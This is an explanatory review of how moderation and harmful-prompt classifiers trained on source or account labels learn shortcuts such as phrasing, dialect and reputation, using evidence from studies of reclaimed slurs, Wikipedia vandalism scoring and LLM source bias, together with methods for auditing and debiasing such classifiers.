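In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the same type of filter after training it on just one harmless and one harmful dataset. It was over 98% accurate on new prompts from those datasets. On two unfamiliar harmful datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, filters built on seven language models caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts. They still correctly classified most harmless prompts from a third unfamiliar dataset, Dolly, so they were labelling most unfamiliar prompts harmless.

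Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on these three datasets, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much a wider range of training sources helps. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly.

| Test dataset | Trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | Trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | Trained on all the other datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* |
|---|---|---|---|
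| HarmBench (harmful) | 29.0 | 7.5 | 42.8 |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 41.7 | 15.2 | 90.8 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 86.0 | 94.2 | 99.6 |

The wider training data gave better results on all three, but the studies used different classifiers, and the larger pool may have contained prompts more like those in the tests. Even with the wider data, the filter missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts.

Wang and colleagues then looked at what the filters had learned. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the filters on familiar data, usually scoring over 95% accuracy, so a high score there doesn't require understanding harm. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Filters built on three models correctly passed only 8%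 to 37% of these harmless prompts. In training, requests phrased this way had appeared mainly in the harmful dataset.

The filters passed 83% to 100% of the harmless versions of HarmBench and AdvBench after GPT-4o reworded them. The rewording was supposed to preserve the meaning, so the filters had evidently reacted to the phrasing. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

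### When language models write the examples

Synthetic data could create another kind of source label. Many language models refuse to write harmful text, so a developer might use one model to write the harmful examples and another to write the harmless ones. Each label would then correspond to one model. If the two models tended to use different phrases or formats, a filter could learn to recognise which model wrote the text, as classifiers learned to recognise the most prolific authors on Twitter.

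This is conjecture, since none of these studies trained a harm filter on such data and then swapped the two models' roles. The closest real case is the DataComp-LM quality classifier. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes its positive examples as instruction data generated by language models and its negative examples as original web text. The classifier may therefore score web pages higher if they sound AI-written. But its positive examples also included answers from Reddit, so AI style can't have been the only signal.

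In two of the experiments on style, the habits of the model that did the rewriting may have affected the results. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used one language model for all their rewriting and didn't have it rewrite the pages in any other style, so the higher scores could partly reflect that model's habits instead of Wikipedia's. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's rewording may have made the prompts sound more like Alpaca, the harmless training set, which an earlier OpenAI model had generated. To separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the harm, researchers could have two models each write harmful and harmless examples, then compare a filter trained on all of them with one trained on harmful examples from one model and harmless examples from the other.

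## The speaker as an input: meaning, account history and named sources

A filter that ignores the speaker will also make mistakes, because the same words can mean different things depending on who says them. A slur is an attack when a stranger shouts it at a gay man, but it is probably affectionate when one of his gay friends greets him with it. A classifier that receives only the text cannot tell the two uses apart, and people often can't either. In a study by Sap and colleagues, annotators rated the same tweets as less offensive when they knew the author's likely race.

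A speaker's past conduct can be informative too, since people who have broken a rule before are more likely than others to break it. Using either kind of information can make a filter more accurate, but it can also harm people who have done nothing wrong.

### Reclaimed slurs

Linguists call it reclamation when members of a group adopt a word that others have used against them. "Queer" is a largely successful example. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the author's identity affects judgements of such words. From tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they chose ones that used a slur in an apparently harmless way but that the classifier Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates for a dataset called QueerReclaimLex.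 In one template, the writer jokes that not all members of the group can code and that "some of us are actually really dumb".

The researchers filled the blanks with eight different slurs and recruited six annotators who were gender-queer, a term that covers transgender and non-binary people. Two annotators judged each sentence twice, once as if its author belonged to the group the slur targets and once as if the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful from an insider and 82.4% from an outsider.

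The definition of harm given to the annotators explains some of this gap. It counted using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority as harmful only if the author was an outsider. An insider's post was harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The annotators also considered how a slur was used. They were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted a slur or objected to it, and stricter with insiders who applied one to other people.

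Dorn and colleagues then tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models that are now several generations old. When GPT-3.5 had no information about the author, it caught 97% of the sentences that were harmful when an insider said them, but only 18% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 80% of the harmless sentences, so flagging every sentence would have worked almost as well.

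Stating that the author was an insider helped GPT-3.5 a little and Llama 2 not at all. Adding four worked examples with explanations to the prompt helped both models much more. The share of harmless sentences they wrongly flagged fell to under 40% for GPT-3.5 and from roughly 70% to just over 20% for Llama 2, but they also missed more harmful sentences. The third language model, Mistral, did not benefit from the examples.

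Dorn and colleagues also conclude that the models couldn't use clues in the text itself, such as the word "us". F1 scores were even lower on the 464 sentences that clearly came from an insider than on the full set. But the reported recall figures imply that only about 15 of those sentences were harmful, so precision and F1 were bound to be low. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless sentences in this subset, compared with 80% overall, so it seems to have responded to the clues, though far too weakly to be useful.

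### Disagreement within a group

Even members of the same group can disagree about a reclaimed slur. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied the f-word, the n-word and the b-word with 21 annotators from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities. The annotators for each word read 100 posts and said whether they would want a moderation system to report each one as hate speech, first if an insider had written it and then if an outsider had.

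For posts by insiders, agreement between annotators was only 0.17 to 0.20 on a kappa-like scale. One reason was missing context. Two annotators read a post about a "lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé. Another reason was that people dispute a group's boundaries. A transgender interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, which they regarded as belonging to gay men.

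Dorn and colleagues had found much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.80 for insiders' posts. Much of the difference probably arose because their annotators applied a written definition that excused most uses by insiders, while Chance and colleagues asked for personal views and gave no training. Chance and colleagues' sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But their study gives good reason to doubt that a platform could settle these cases by finding an annotator from the right group.

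The study also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's scores. For the n-word, the average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report a post was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective therefore scored these posts roughly as the annotators would if the author were not Black. For the b-word, which is now common in everyday speech, the gap was about the same whether or not the author belonged to the group the word targets. A single rule for all reclaimed slurs would not account for this difference between the two words.

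### Rules that depend on intent

Many platform rules depend on what the speaker meant. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a review of platform policies and detection research, quotes several. Instagram's guidelines allowed users to share hate speech in order to challenge it, but asked them to make that intention clear. TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does attack" a group, so an attack could break the rule even if the speaker didn't intend it.

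Short texts rarely reveal intent. In the review's example, someone threatens to kill a housemate for leaving the dishes again, and the classifier ToxicBERT flags this as a threat. The review recommends showing annotators more context, including the conversation and the user's history, but notes that this reduces privacy and tires annotators, who may also interpret the extra information differently.

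Meta's rule on slurs shows how such a policy can fail. Meta allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, but only if the intent is clear. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that Meta removed despite this exception. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, alerted the company to the appeals, and Meta restored all five posts. In one, a drag performer in Greece used a slur for gay men to describe their own walk and clothes. In another, an Indian user told the story of a 19th-century revolutionary from the Dalit community, whose caste name has also been used as an insult. In *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025), Meta admits to the same kind of error in an earlier case.

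The posts and some local knowledge were enough for Meta to correct these mistakes, and none of its explanations relied on the user's account record. Meta pointed to speakers using the words about themselves, to a caption that explained the historical purpose, and to the way people in Ecuador use the word "cholo" with friends. Because these cases come from appeals, they don't show how often Meta makes this mistake.

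Even moderators with local knowledge can disagree. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, describes an earlier post with pictures that contained Arabic slurs. One moderator restored it on appeal, another removed it after a new complaint, and a fifth review upheld the removal. All the moderators were fluent in Arabic.

A platform can also ask users what they meant. The review of intent suggests prompting them to state their purpose when they post. The Oversight Board has recommended letting users say on appeal that an exception applies, and Meta has partly introduced this. Users can lie, so such a statement is weak evidence by itself, but it doesn't require the platform to guess anyone's identity.

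### Guessing the speaker's identity

Dorn and colleagues could tell the models who had written a post. A platform usually doesn't know the author's identity, and inferring it is risky. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer it in a contest on recognising reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish tweets. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, read each tweet with the author's profile and guessed whether the author was affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. The researchers trained a smaller model to reproduce these guesses, then combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs.

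Adding the guesses did not help. Macro F1 with the guesses was 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier, and neither difference was statistically significant. The ordinary classifier also used the profiles, so the result suggests that an explicit guess about identity adds little to the profiles, not that the profiles are useless.

Belonging to the community also didn't mean that an author was reclaiming a slur. DeepSeek assigned 430 of the 1,086 Italian tweets to affiliated authors, but only 207 of the 1,086 used a term in a reclaimed way. If a platform had exempted every author DeepSeek considered affiliated, more than half of the exempted tweets would not have been reclaimed uses. The smaller model matched DeepSeek's guesses only 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish. Tedeschini and Fasulo don't claim that DeepSeek's guesses were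 accurate, and they warn about privacy, consent and misclassification.

Guessing sexual orientation from a profile would deny the exception to a gay user whose profile is blank, and could grant it to a hostile user who adds a rainbow flag. Even correct guesses are risky, because a list of users' likely sexual orientations would be dangerous if it leaked or a government demanded it. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for moderation because it supports surveillance. Relying on what people disclose in a post avoids most of this danger but leaves some cases unresolved.

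A speaker's identity can help explain an ambiguous word, but it should make no difference to how a filter scores "good morning" or a plain threat. If texts are labelled harmful because the speaker is on a ban list, both get the same label. To test whether a filter uses identity to interpret a text or reputation to judge it, its builder can change the information about the speaker and check whether the scores of unambiguous texts change.

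### Account history as a predictor

Reputation has a more defensible use in deciding which posts to review first. Bayes' rule shows how an account's record should combine with the wording of a post. The odds of harm are the probability that a post is harmful divided by the probability that it is not:

odds of harm = odds for this account's posts in general × how many times more common the wording is in harmful posts than in harmless ones

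In the earlier worked example, 20% of posts from flagged accounts were harmful (odds of 0.25), compared with 1% of posts from other accounts (odds of about 0.01). Suppose a post contains an insult that is ten times as common in harmful posts as in harmless ones, whichever kind of account it comes from. Multiplying the odds by ten gives a 71% chance of harm if the post is from a flagged account and a 9% chance if it is from another account. A platform that can review only some of its posts should start with the one from the flagged account.

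A greeting that is a thousand times rarer in harmful posts than in harmless ones has only a 0.025% chance of being harmful, even when it comes from the flagged account. A bad record used this way has little effect on plainly harmless posts. But even the insult from the flagged account has a 29% chance of being harmless, which is a reason for someone to read it before the platform removes it.

Wikipedia provides some of the best evidence on this use of reputation. Anyone can edit most of its articles, and volunteers called patrollers revert (undo) bad edits with the help of software that scores each edit. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, built a scoring model with data from 47 language editions. In their test data, editors reverted anonymous edits 7.9 times as often as edits from registered accounts. A rule that flagged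 every anonymous edit and nothing else had a ROC AUC of 0.75.

The researchers trained their model with and without information about the user, such as whether the person was registered.

| | Without user information | With user information |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, all edits | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| ROC AUC, anonymous edits only | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Precision when the model catches 75% of reverted edits | 20% | 28% |
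| Flag rate for anonymous edits ÷ flag rate for registered users' edits | 3.1 | 9.5 |

User information made the model better overall, and patrollers would spend less time reviewing good edits. But it hardly improved the ranking of anonymous edits against each other, so most of the gain evidently came from ranking anonymous edits as a group above those from registered users.

The change that brought this improvement also reduced accuracy on anonymous edits, from 64% to 55% on a balanced set at the default threshold. Together with the reported F1 scores, this implies that the share of acceptable anonymous edits that the model flagged rose from about 56% to about 86%. A higher threshold would reduce those false flags, but the model would then miss more unacceptable edits.

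Trokhymovych and colleagues consider a model fair if it flags the two groups' edits in the same ratio as editors revert them. By that standard, a ratio of 9.5 is close to the target of 7.9 and much better than the 20.0 of ORES, the system Wikipedia was using. However, this standard works only if reverts reflect the quality of edits and not how closely patrollers look at different editors.

### What happens when software draws attention to an edit

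TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, tested whether drawing attention to an edit affects whether it is reverted. They studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia in which a tool put a coloured mark beside any edit whose ORES score passed a threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are almost the same except for the mark, so comparing them comes close to a randomised experiment on its effect. The table shows their estimates of the percentage of edits that other editors reverted within 48 hours.

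| Threshold and editor | Just below, no mark | Just above, marked |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", unregistered | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| "Maybe damaging", registered | 4.6 | 14.3 |
| "Likely damaging", unregistered | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| "Likely damaging", registered | 15.5 | 44.5 |

When the software had not marked an edit, patrollers reverted unregistered editors' edits two to three times as often as those by registered editors with similar scores. Marking edits raised the revert rate for both groups, but much more for registered editors, so the gap narrowed. Patrollers had apparently been overlooking poor edits by people with accounts. Software that draws attention to the edit can therefore make moderation fairer to people with a bad reputation.

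The evidence for this is mixed. At the highest threshold, "very likely damaging", the mark had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors. It also widened the gap between registered editors with and without a user page (a Wikipedia profile). At the lowest threshold, reverts rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a page, who are often newcomers, and from 4.0% to 7.4% for editors with a page. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that patrollers may not have been unfairly suspicious of editors without pages in the first place, or that the mark reinforces some signals of reputation and replaces others.

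More reverts could also mean more mistakes, so the researchers measured the share of reverts that a third person later undid. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the mark reduced this share slightly for unregistered editors, from 3.08% to 2.81%. The researchers detected no change for editors without user pages. An undone revert is only a rough sign of a mistake, because many wrongly reverted edits probably never get a second look.

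### How scrutiny can create a bad reputation

The mark roughly tripled recorded violations by registered editors at the lowest threshold, although the edits on either side of that threshold were nearly identical. An account's record therefore depends on how closely people watch it as well as on what it does. If the record then determines how closely people watch the account, a small initial difference can grow.

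Suppose two groups of accounts each write 1,000 posts a month, and 100 of each group's posts are harmful. Moderators can review 800 posts a month across both groups. They choose posts at random within each group and recognise every harmful post they read. In the first month they review more posts from Group A, perhaps because of an old incident. In the second month the platform sees that Group A has more recorded violations and moves another 200 reviews from Group B to Group A.

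| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First month: posts reviewed | 500 | 300 |
| First month: violations recorded | 50 | 30 |
| Second month: posts reviewed | 700 | 100 |
| Second month: violations recorded | 70 | 10 |
| Total violations recorded | 120 | 40 |

After one month, Group A's record looks 1.7 times as bad as Group B's. After two, it looks three times as bad, though the groups have behaved identically. If the platform had divided the second month's reviews in proportion to the first month's violations, the ratio would have stayed at 1.7. That rule would keep the error from growing but would never correct it.

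Dividing violations by the number of posts reviewed reveals the problem: the rate is 10% for both groups. This comparison works only because the moderators chose posts at random. If they had chosen posts based on classifier scores or user complaints, the reviewed posts would not be typical, and the platform would need a separate random sample to compare the groups.

Wikipedia's software is partly exposed to this loop. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained their model on reverts, and patrollers can usually see whether an editor is registered when they decide what to revert. ORES is better protected because the volunteers who label its training edits can't see who made them. But its builders also included edits by established editors, which they assumed were not damaging because of who made them. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that ORES was biased against unregistered editors and, to a lesser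 extent, against those without user pages.

### Naming a source to a language model

A language model can react to a speaker's reputation without any account history, because its training data contains associations with countries, organisations and kinds of people. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with four models that have since been superseded: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination policy or the war in Ukraine, making 4,800 in all.

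All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt gave no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. These attributions were often false, so the same text could appear under any of them.

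When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rating model and writing model. This suggests that the models found each other's statements acceptable, although many were moderate enough that few readers would object strongly. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. For DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, the average fell by 6.2 percentage points across all topics. The effect was larger for statements about politics and international relations.

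| Model | Change in agreement on international topics when the source was "a person from China" (points) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

Attribution to an unspecified language model mattered much less. It lowered agreement in three of the models by less than one point and raised it in o3-mini by 0.6 points.

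Some ratings fell to 0% when the speaker's country was named. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare for everyone 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system.

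Germani and Spitale think the models associated people with their government's position and gave lower ratings to statements that didn't fit it. They doubt that the ratings reflected hostility towards Chinese people. The American example supports this explanation, as do the results on the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek's agreement was slightly higher for statements attributed to Chinese people. Even if the explanation is right, dissidents' statements would still get lower ratings because they contradicted the government.

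The study measured agreement rather than harm, so it doesn't show that a safety filter would make the same errors. But it suggests that including an author's name, nationality or employer in a moderation prompt could bias the result. A press release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, advises asking the same question with and without the source and treating any change in the answer as a likely sign of bias. That makes sense for an argument about Taiwan, whose merits don't depend on who makes it, but a model's rating of a reclaimed slur sometimes should change with the speaker.

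## Tests and repairs for classifiers trained on source labels

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether language models react to the speaker by comparing three models' false positive rates under openings such as "In a discussion about politics, a Democrat commented:". A classifier trained on source labels usually receives only the text, so its builder can't vary the speaker this way and has to look for signs of the source in the data, the scores and the errors.

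### An audit, starting with the cheapest checks

The first step is to count how many harmful and harmless texts each account, forum or outlet contributed. If people judged the texts, the builder can also score a rule that gives every text its source's most common label. A classifier that doesn't beat this rule may have learned nothing about harm. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, a rule based on only two users scored 87%. If the labels were assigned by source, the rule always matches them, so it is more useful to count how many sources each label covers. Capping the number of texts per user helps when a few people dominate, but not when every source has only one label.

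The second step is to compare a random split with a source-disjoint one, in which no source appears in both the training and the test data. The builder should repeat the source-disjoint split several times, because the result depends on which sources end up in the test set. Zhou and colleagues saw this with news outlets. They also recommend splitting by date, because a story from the training data can reappear in the test data under another outlet's name. In two days of October 2018, for example, more than 60 outlets published over 100 articles about the trade agreement between the US, Canada and Mexico.

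A large drop in performance on new sources suggests that the classifier relied on particular sources, or that the new ones contain different kinds of harm. A classifier can show no drop and still rely on a trait that flagged sources share. In the earlier worked example, a program that detects only the dialect gets a ROC AUC of 0.65 on source labels, and it would do about as well on new accounts, because new flagged accounts also use the dialect more.

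The third step is to shuffle the labels among the sources, retrain, and test on a random split, as Zhou and colleagues did with news outlets. If the model scores much higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, sources with the same label have something in common, which could be harm but could also be dialect or a favourite topic. With few sources, a single shuffle can leave most labels unchanged, so it helps to shuffle several times.

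The fourth step is to train a simple word-count classifier on the same labels and examine the words with the largest weights. Zhou and colleagues did this with the headlines in FakeNewsNet, and the top words for unreliable news included "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner". The simple classifier was about 78% accurate, while a BERT model that was also given the articles reached only 81%. On r/Fakeddit, a set of Reddit posts with source labels, word counts scored 86.9%, slightly above the published 86.4% for BERT. When a much more capable model gains little or nothing, a few words are probably enough to predict most of the labels.

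In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues at Twitter (2022) applied the same method to the mistakes of a filter that stopped mildly abusive tweets from being recommended to people who didn't follow the author. They trained a word-count model to predict which tweets the filter had flagged but human annotators had not, and read the 350 words with the largest weights. These included "gay" and "muslim", reclaimed slurs, "racist" (which often appears in replies to abuse), and the names of places in the news, such as Ethiopia and Palestine. The method requires human labels but no data on anyone's race or dialect, and it can find words nobody would have thought to test.

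### How many texts to label by hand

Only the last step directly measures errors in judging harm. The builder draws random texts from flagged and unflagged sources, in each dialect, and asks people to judge them without knowing their sources. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts, because other annotators may mistake features of the dialect for toxicity.

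Suppose the sample contains 200 harmless texts in the dialect and 200 outside it, and the classifier flags 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. The gap is 10 points, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.069

The true gap is therefore 10 points, give or take 7. That is enough to conclude that a gap exists, but not to tell whether it is 3 points or 17. Halving the margin would take four times as many texts. Measuring missed harm requires far more reading. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, people would have to read about 69,000 random tweets to find 200 hateful ones.

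Matched pairs give a smaller margin of error for the same number of texts. Kim and colleagues tested every prompt in both standard English and dialect, and used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the filter's two decisions differ. Suppose that out of 200 prompts, a filter flags both versions of 15, only the dialect version of 25, and only the standard version of 5. The rates are again 20% for dialect and 10% for standard English, but the margin of error for the difference falls to about 5 points.

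Matched pairs of sentences can also help explain why false positive rates differ between groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, changing only the name of the group. Most of the apparent gaps in false positives between groups disappeared, because they had come from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On a real platform, however, people who use those words would still get more false flags. An audit therefore needs real posts to find out who is affected, as well as matched sentences to help explain the cause.

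### Correcting the scores

The hand-labelled sample can also serve to correct the classifier's scores without retraining it. The builder uses it to estimate r0 and r1, the shares of harmless and harmful texts that come from flagged sources, and rearranges the straight-line equation:

probability of harm = (score − r0) ÷ (r1 − r0)

r1 is hard to estimate when harm is rare. Suppose the builder in the worked example labels 500 posts from unflagged accounts and finds five harmful ones. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, so r1 could be as high as 0.87 or as low as 0.49.

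Even exact values don't help enough if r0 and r1 vary with the wording. The table shows the worked example after a single correction with r1 = 0.69 and r0 = 0.082.

| | Score | After a single correction | True probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the dialect | 0.264 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Harmless, not in the dialect | 0.056 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Harmful, in the dialect | 0.899 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Harmful, not in the dialect | 0.597 | 0.85 | 1 |

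The correction gives a plainly harmless dialect post a 30% chance of being harmful, because 26.4% of such posts come from flagged accounts, not 8.2%. It also leaves the posts in the same order, so a moderator working down the list would read the same posts first. Its one advantage here is that it produces probabilities well below 0 or above 1, which are a sign that the independence assumption has failed.

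Separate corrections for each dialect would fix this example, but the builder would need to identify the dialect of every incoming post and find enough harmful posts in each dialect to estimate r1. That may be feasible for one dialect, but nobody can label a sample for every combination of style and topic. It may be better to train on the hand labels directly. In the SemEval contest on partisan news, 645 hand-labelled articles were more useful than 600,000 labelled according to their publisher.

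### Removing the source from the model's representation

Adversarial training is meant to prevent a classifier from using certain information. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* applied it to dialect. The model has three parts: an encoder that turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier that predicts abuse from those numbers, and an adversary that uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in African American English. After ordinary training, the researchers alternated between training the adversary to predict the dialect and training the encoder and classifier to predict abuse while pushing the adversary's output towards a probability of 0.5. In the encoder and classifier's training, pushing the output towards 0.5 had 95% of the weight and predicting abuse had 5%.

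On the Founta data, the share of non-abusive AAE tweets that the model classified as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. On the Davidson data, the false positive rate for offensive language rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. A rate near 40% therefore has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the rise may be due to chance.

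The method also removed only part of the dialect information. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, depending on the dataset, and when the researchers trained for longer, the model became much worse at detecting abuse.

Source labels pose a more basic obstacle, because the classifier's task is to predict whether a text comes from a flagged source, and an encoder that completely hid that information would leave it nothing to learn. A builder could instead train the adversary to predict which of the flagged accounts wrote a text. That should make the model less likely to memorise individual accounts, but its encoding would still carry a dialect that most flagged accounts share, because the dialect doesn't help the adversary tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues tried a related idea on news, training a model to reduce the differences between its representations of outlets, and saw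 no significant improvement in preliminary tests.

### Debiasing for dialect

Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several other methods on 86,000 tweets from the Founta data. One method trains a small model that receives only a tweet's estimated dialect, alongside a full model that receives the text. During training, the method combines the two models' predictions, so the full model gains little by learning what dialect alone predicts. The researchers discard the small model after training.

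A second method keeps only a third of the training tweets, the ones where a model's confidence in the given label stayed low throughout training, because easy examples are more likely to contain shortcuts. The third method changes the labels. GPT-3 translated AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and the researchers relabelled the original as harmless if a classifier rated the translation harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

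For each resulting classifier, the table shows the share of harmless AAE tweets it flagged, its F1 score for toxic tweets, and the share it flagged in a separate sample of tweets by people who had reported their race.

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets flagged (%) | F1 | Flagged, African American authors (%) | Flagged, White authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8 | 92.3 | 12.6 | 7.2 |
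| With a dialect-only model | 16.1 | 92.3 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| A random third of the data | 16.7 | 92.2 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| The hardest third | 13.7 | 92.6 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Relabelled by translation | 12.7 | 91.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 |

The dialect-only model barely helped. Training on the hardest third reduced false flags on AAE, but in the last two columns it lowered the rates for both groups, and the ratio between them rose slightly, from 1.74 to 1.84. Relabelling lowered the ratio to 1.53. It also lowered F1 slightly, but that drop may not be real, because the test labels contain the same bias as the original training labels. Zhou, Sap and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than debiasing a model trained on bad ones. They still warn against using their translation method in practice. GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and when three of the researchers checked 50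 of the new labels, they agreed with only 84% on average.

Reducing one bias can increase another. Using the same combined training to stop a model from relying on swear words cut false flags on harmless tweets with swear words from 65% to 44%. But F1 fell by nearly seven points, and false flags rose from 10% to 14% on tweets that neutrally mentioned a minority.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) reweights training examples, which had some effect on racial bias, according to Zhou, Sap and colleagues. In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022), Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze balanced the Davidson data by dialect and gender, but this did not reduce the flagging of AAE, probably because annotators had labelled 93% of the AAE tweets offensive. Adding more tweets with the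 same labels only repeats the error, whereas the balanced dialect data that worked for Kim and colleagues included many harmless examples.

Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 random tweets that contained words from their list, most of them harmless. This is the same idea as the anti-racist counterexamples for white supremacist text. The gap between the words that the filter handled best and worst narrowed, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the filter got better on some words and worse on others, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

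### Relabelling with a written policy

A language model can now relabel the texts by applying a platform's written policy to each one. Leaving the author out of the prompt keeps the ban list from influencing the new labels and avoids the reactions that Germani and Spitale found when they named a speaker's country. But the model may have learned other associations in training.

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, a policy that separates hate speech from merely offensive posts and from normal ones. The model labelled 41% of the non-hateful posts about eight tracked groups as hate speech. It made the same error on 9 of the 11 non-hateful posts about Jewish people. The 41% is a high error rate on a distinction the policy draws, but it is not a false positive rate for harmless text, because some of the posts were offensive.

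A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, then studied the small model's errors on 480 labelled posts and wrote ten extra rules. The small model checks the exceptions under each policy heading before the rules that define a violation. Errors on the tracked groups fell from 56 of 137 posts (41%) to 23 (17%). The rules fixed 79 errors and introduced 37 new ones, and macro F1 rose from 58.9 to 68.4. The rules also helped two other models that had played no part in writing them.

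On a second dataset, the method improved macro F1 but raised the error rate on tracked groups from 7.4% (two of 27 posts) to 18.5% (five of 27). These numbers are too small to tell whether the rules did harm. The baseline errors there were mostly missed hate. The new rules were meant to catch more of it, so some extra false flags would be unsurprising.

Policy-reading models also miss harm unevenly. All four models Wang and Song tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. Yet Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, the models tended to call the missed sentence about women a personal dislike, but the identical sentence about another group an attack on that group. Adding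 a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. One model followed the definition so closely that it started missing hatred of immigrants, whom the definition leaves out.

Definitions had similarly uneven effects on how models handled reclaimed slurs. When Chance and Chang explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory uses in the prompt, some models agreed more with annotators from the affected communities and others agreed less. When they told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is allowed, its average score for a violation fell by 0.13 on reclaimed uses and by 0.06 on derogatory ones, so part of the improvement was general leniency. Most of the models in that audit are old, but a clear policy didn't guarantee even treatment from the newer models in the other two studies either.

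Törnberg also found that language models used as annotators are biased against AAE. Relabelling a banned account's posts with such a model would mark most of the greetings as harmless, but it could bring back some of the dialect bias that the builder wanted to remove. None of these studies relabels a source-labelled training set, retrains the classifier and compares its errors before and after. A builder who does this should hand-check a sample of the new labels from each source and dialect before training on them.

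### When a source label is good enough

Source labels are reasonable when the decision is about the source, such as whether to block a news outlet. Scores from a classifier trained on them can also help order a queue for human review if the audit finds similar false positive rates across dialects and topics. These scores are a poor basis for automatically removing individual posts.

The safest use of source labels is to choose which posts people will annotate, because an annotator can then overrule the label. In the worked example, 1,000 random posts would contain about 29 harmful ones, compared with 200 in 1,000 posts from flagged accounts. Twitter benefited similarly from choosing tweets that its existing filter scored highly or that users were likely to report. According to Yee and colleagues' counts, annotators found 30% of those tweets abusive, compared with 2% in a random sample weighted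 by views.

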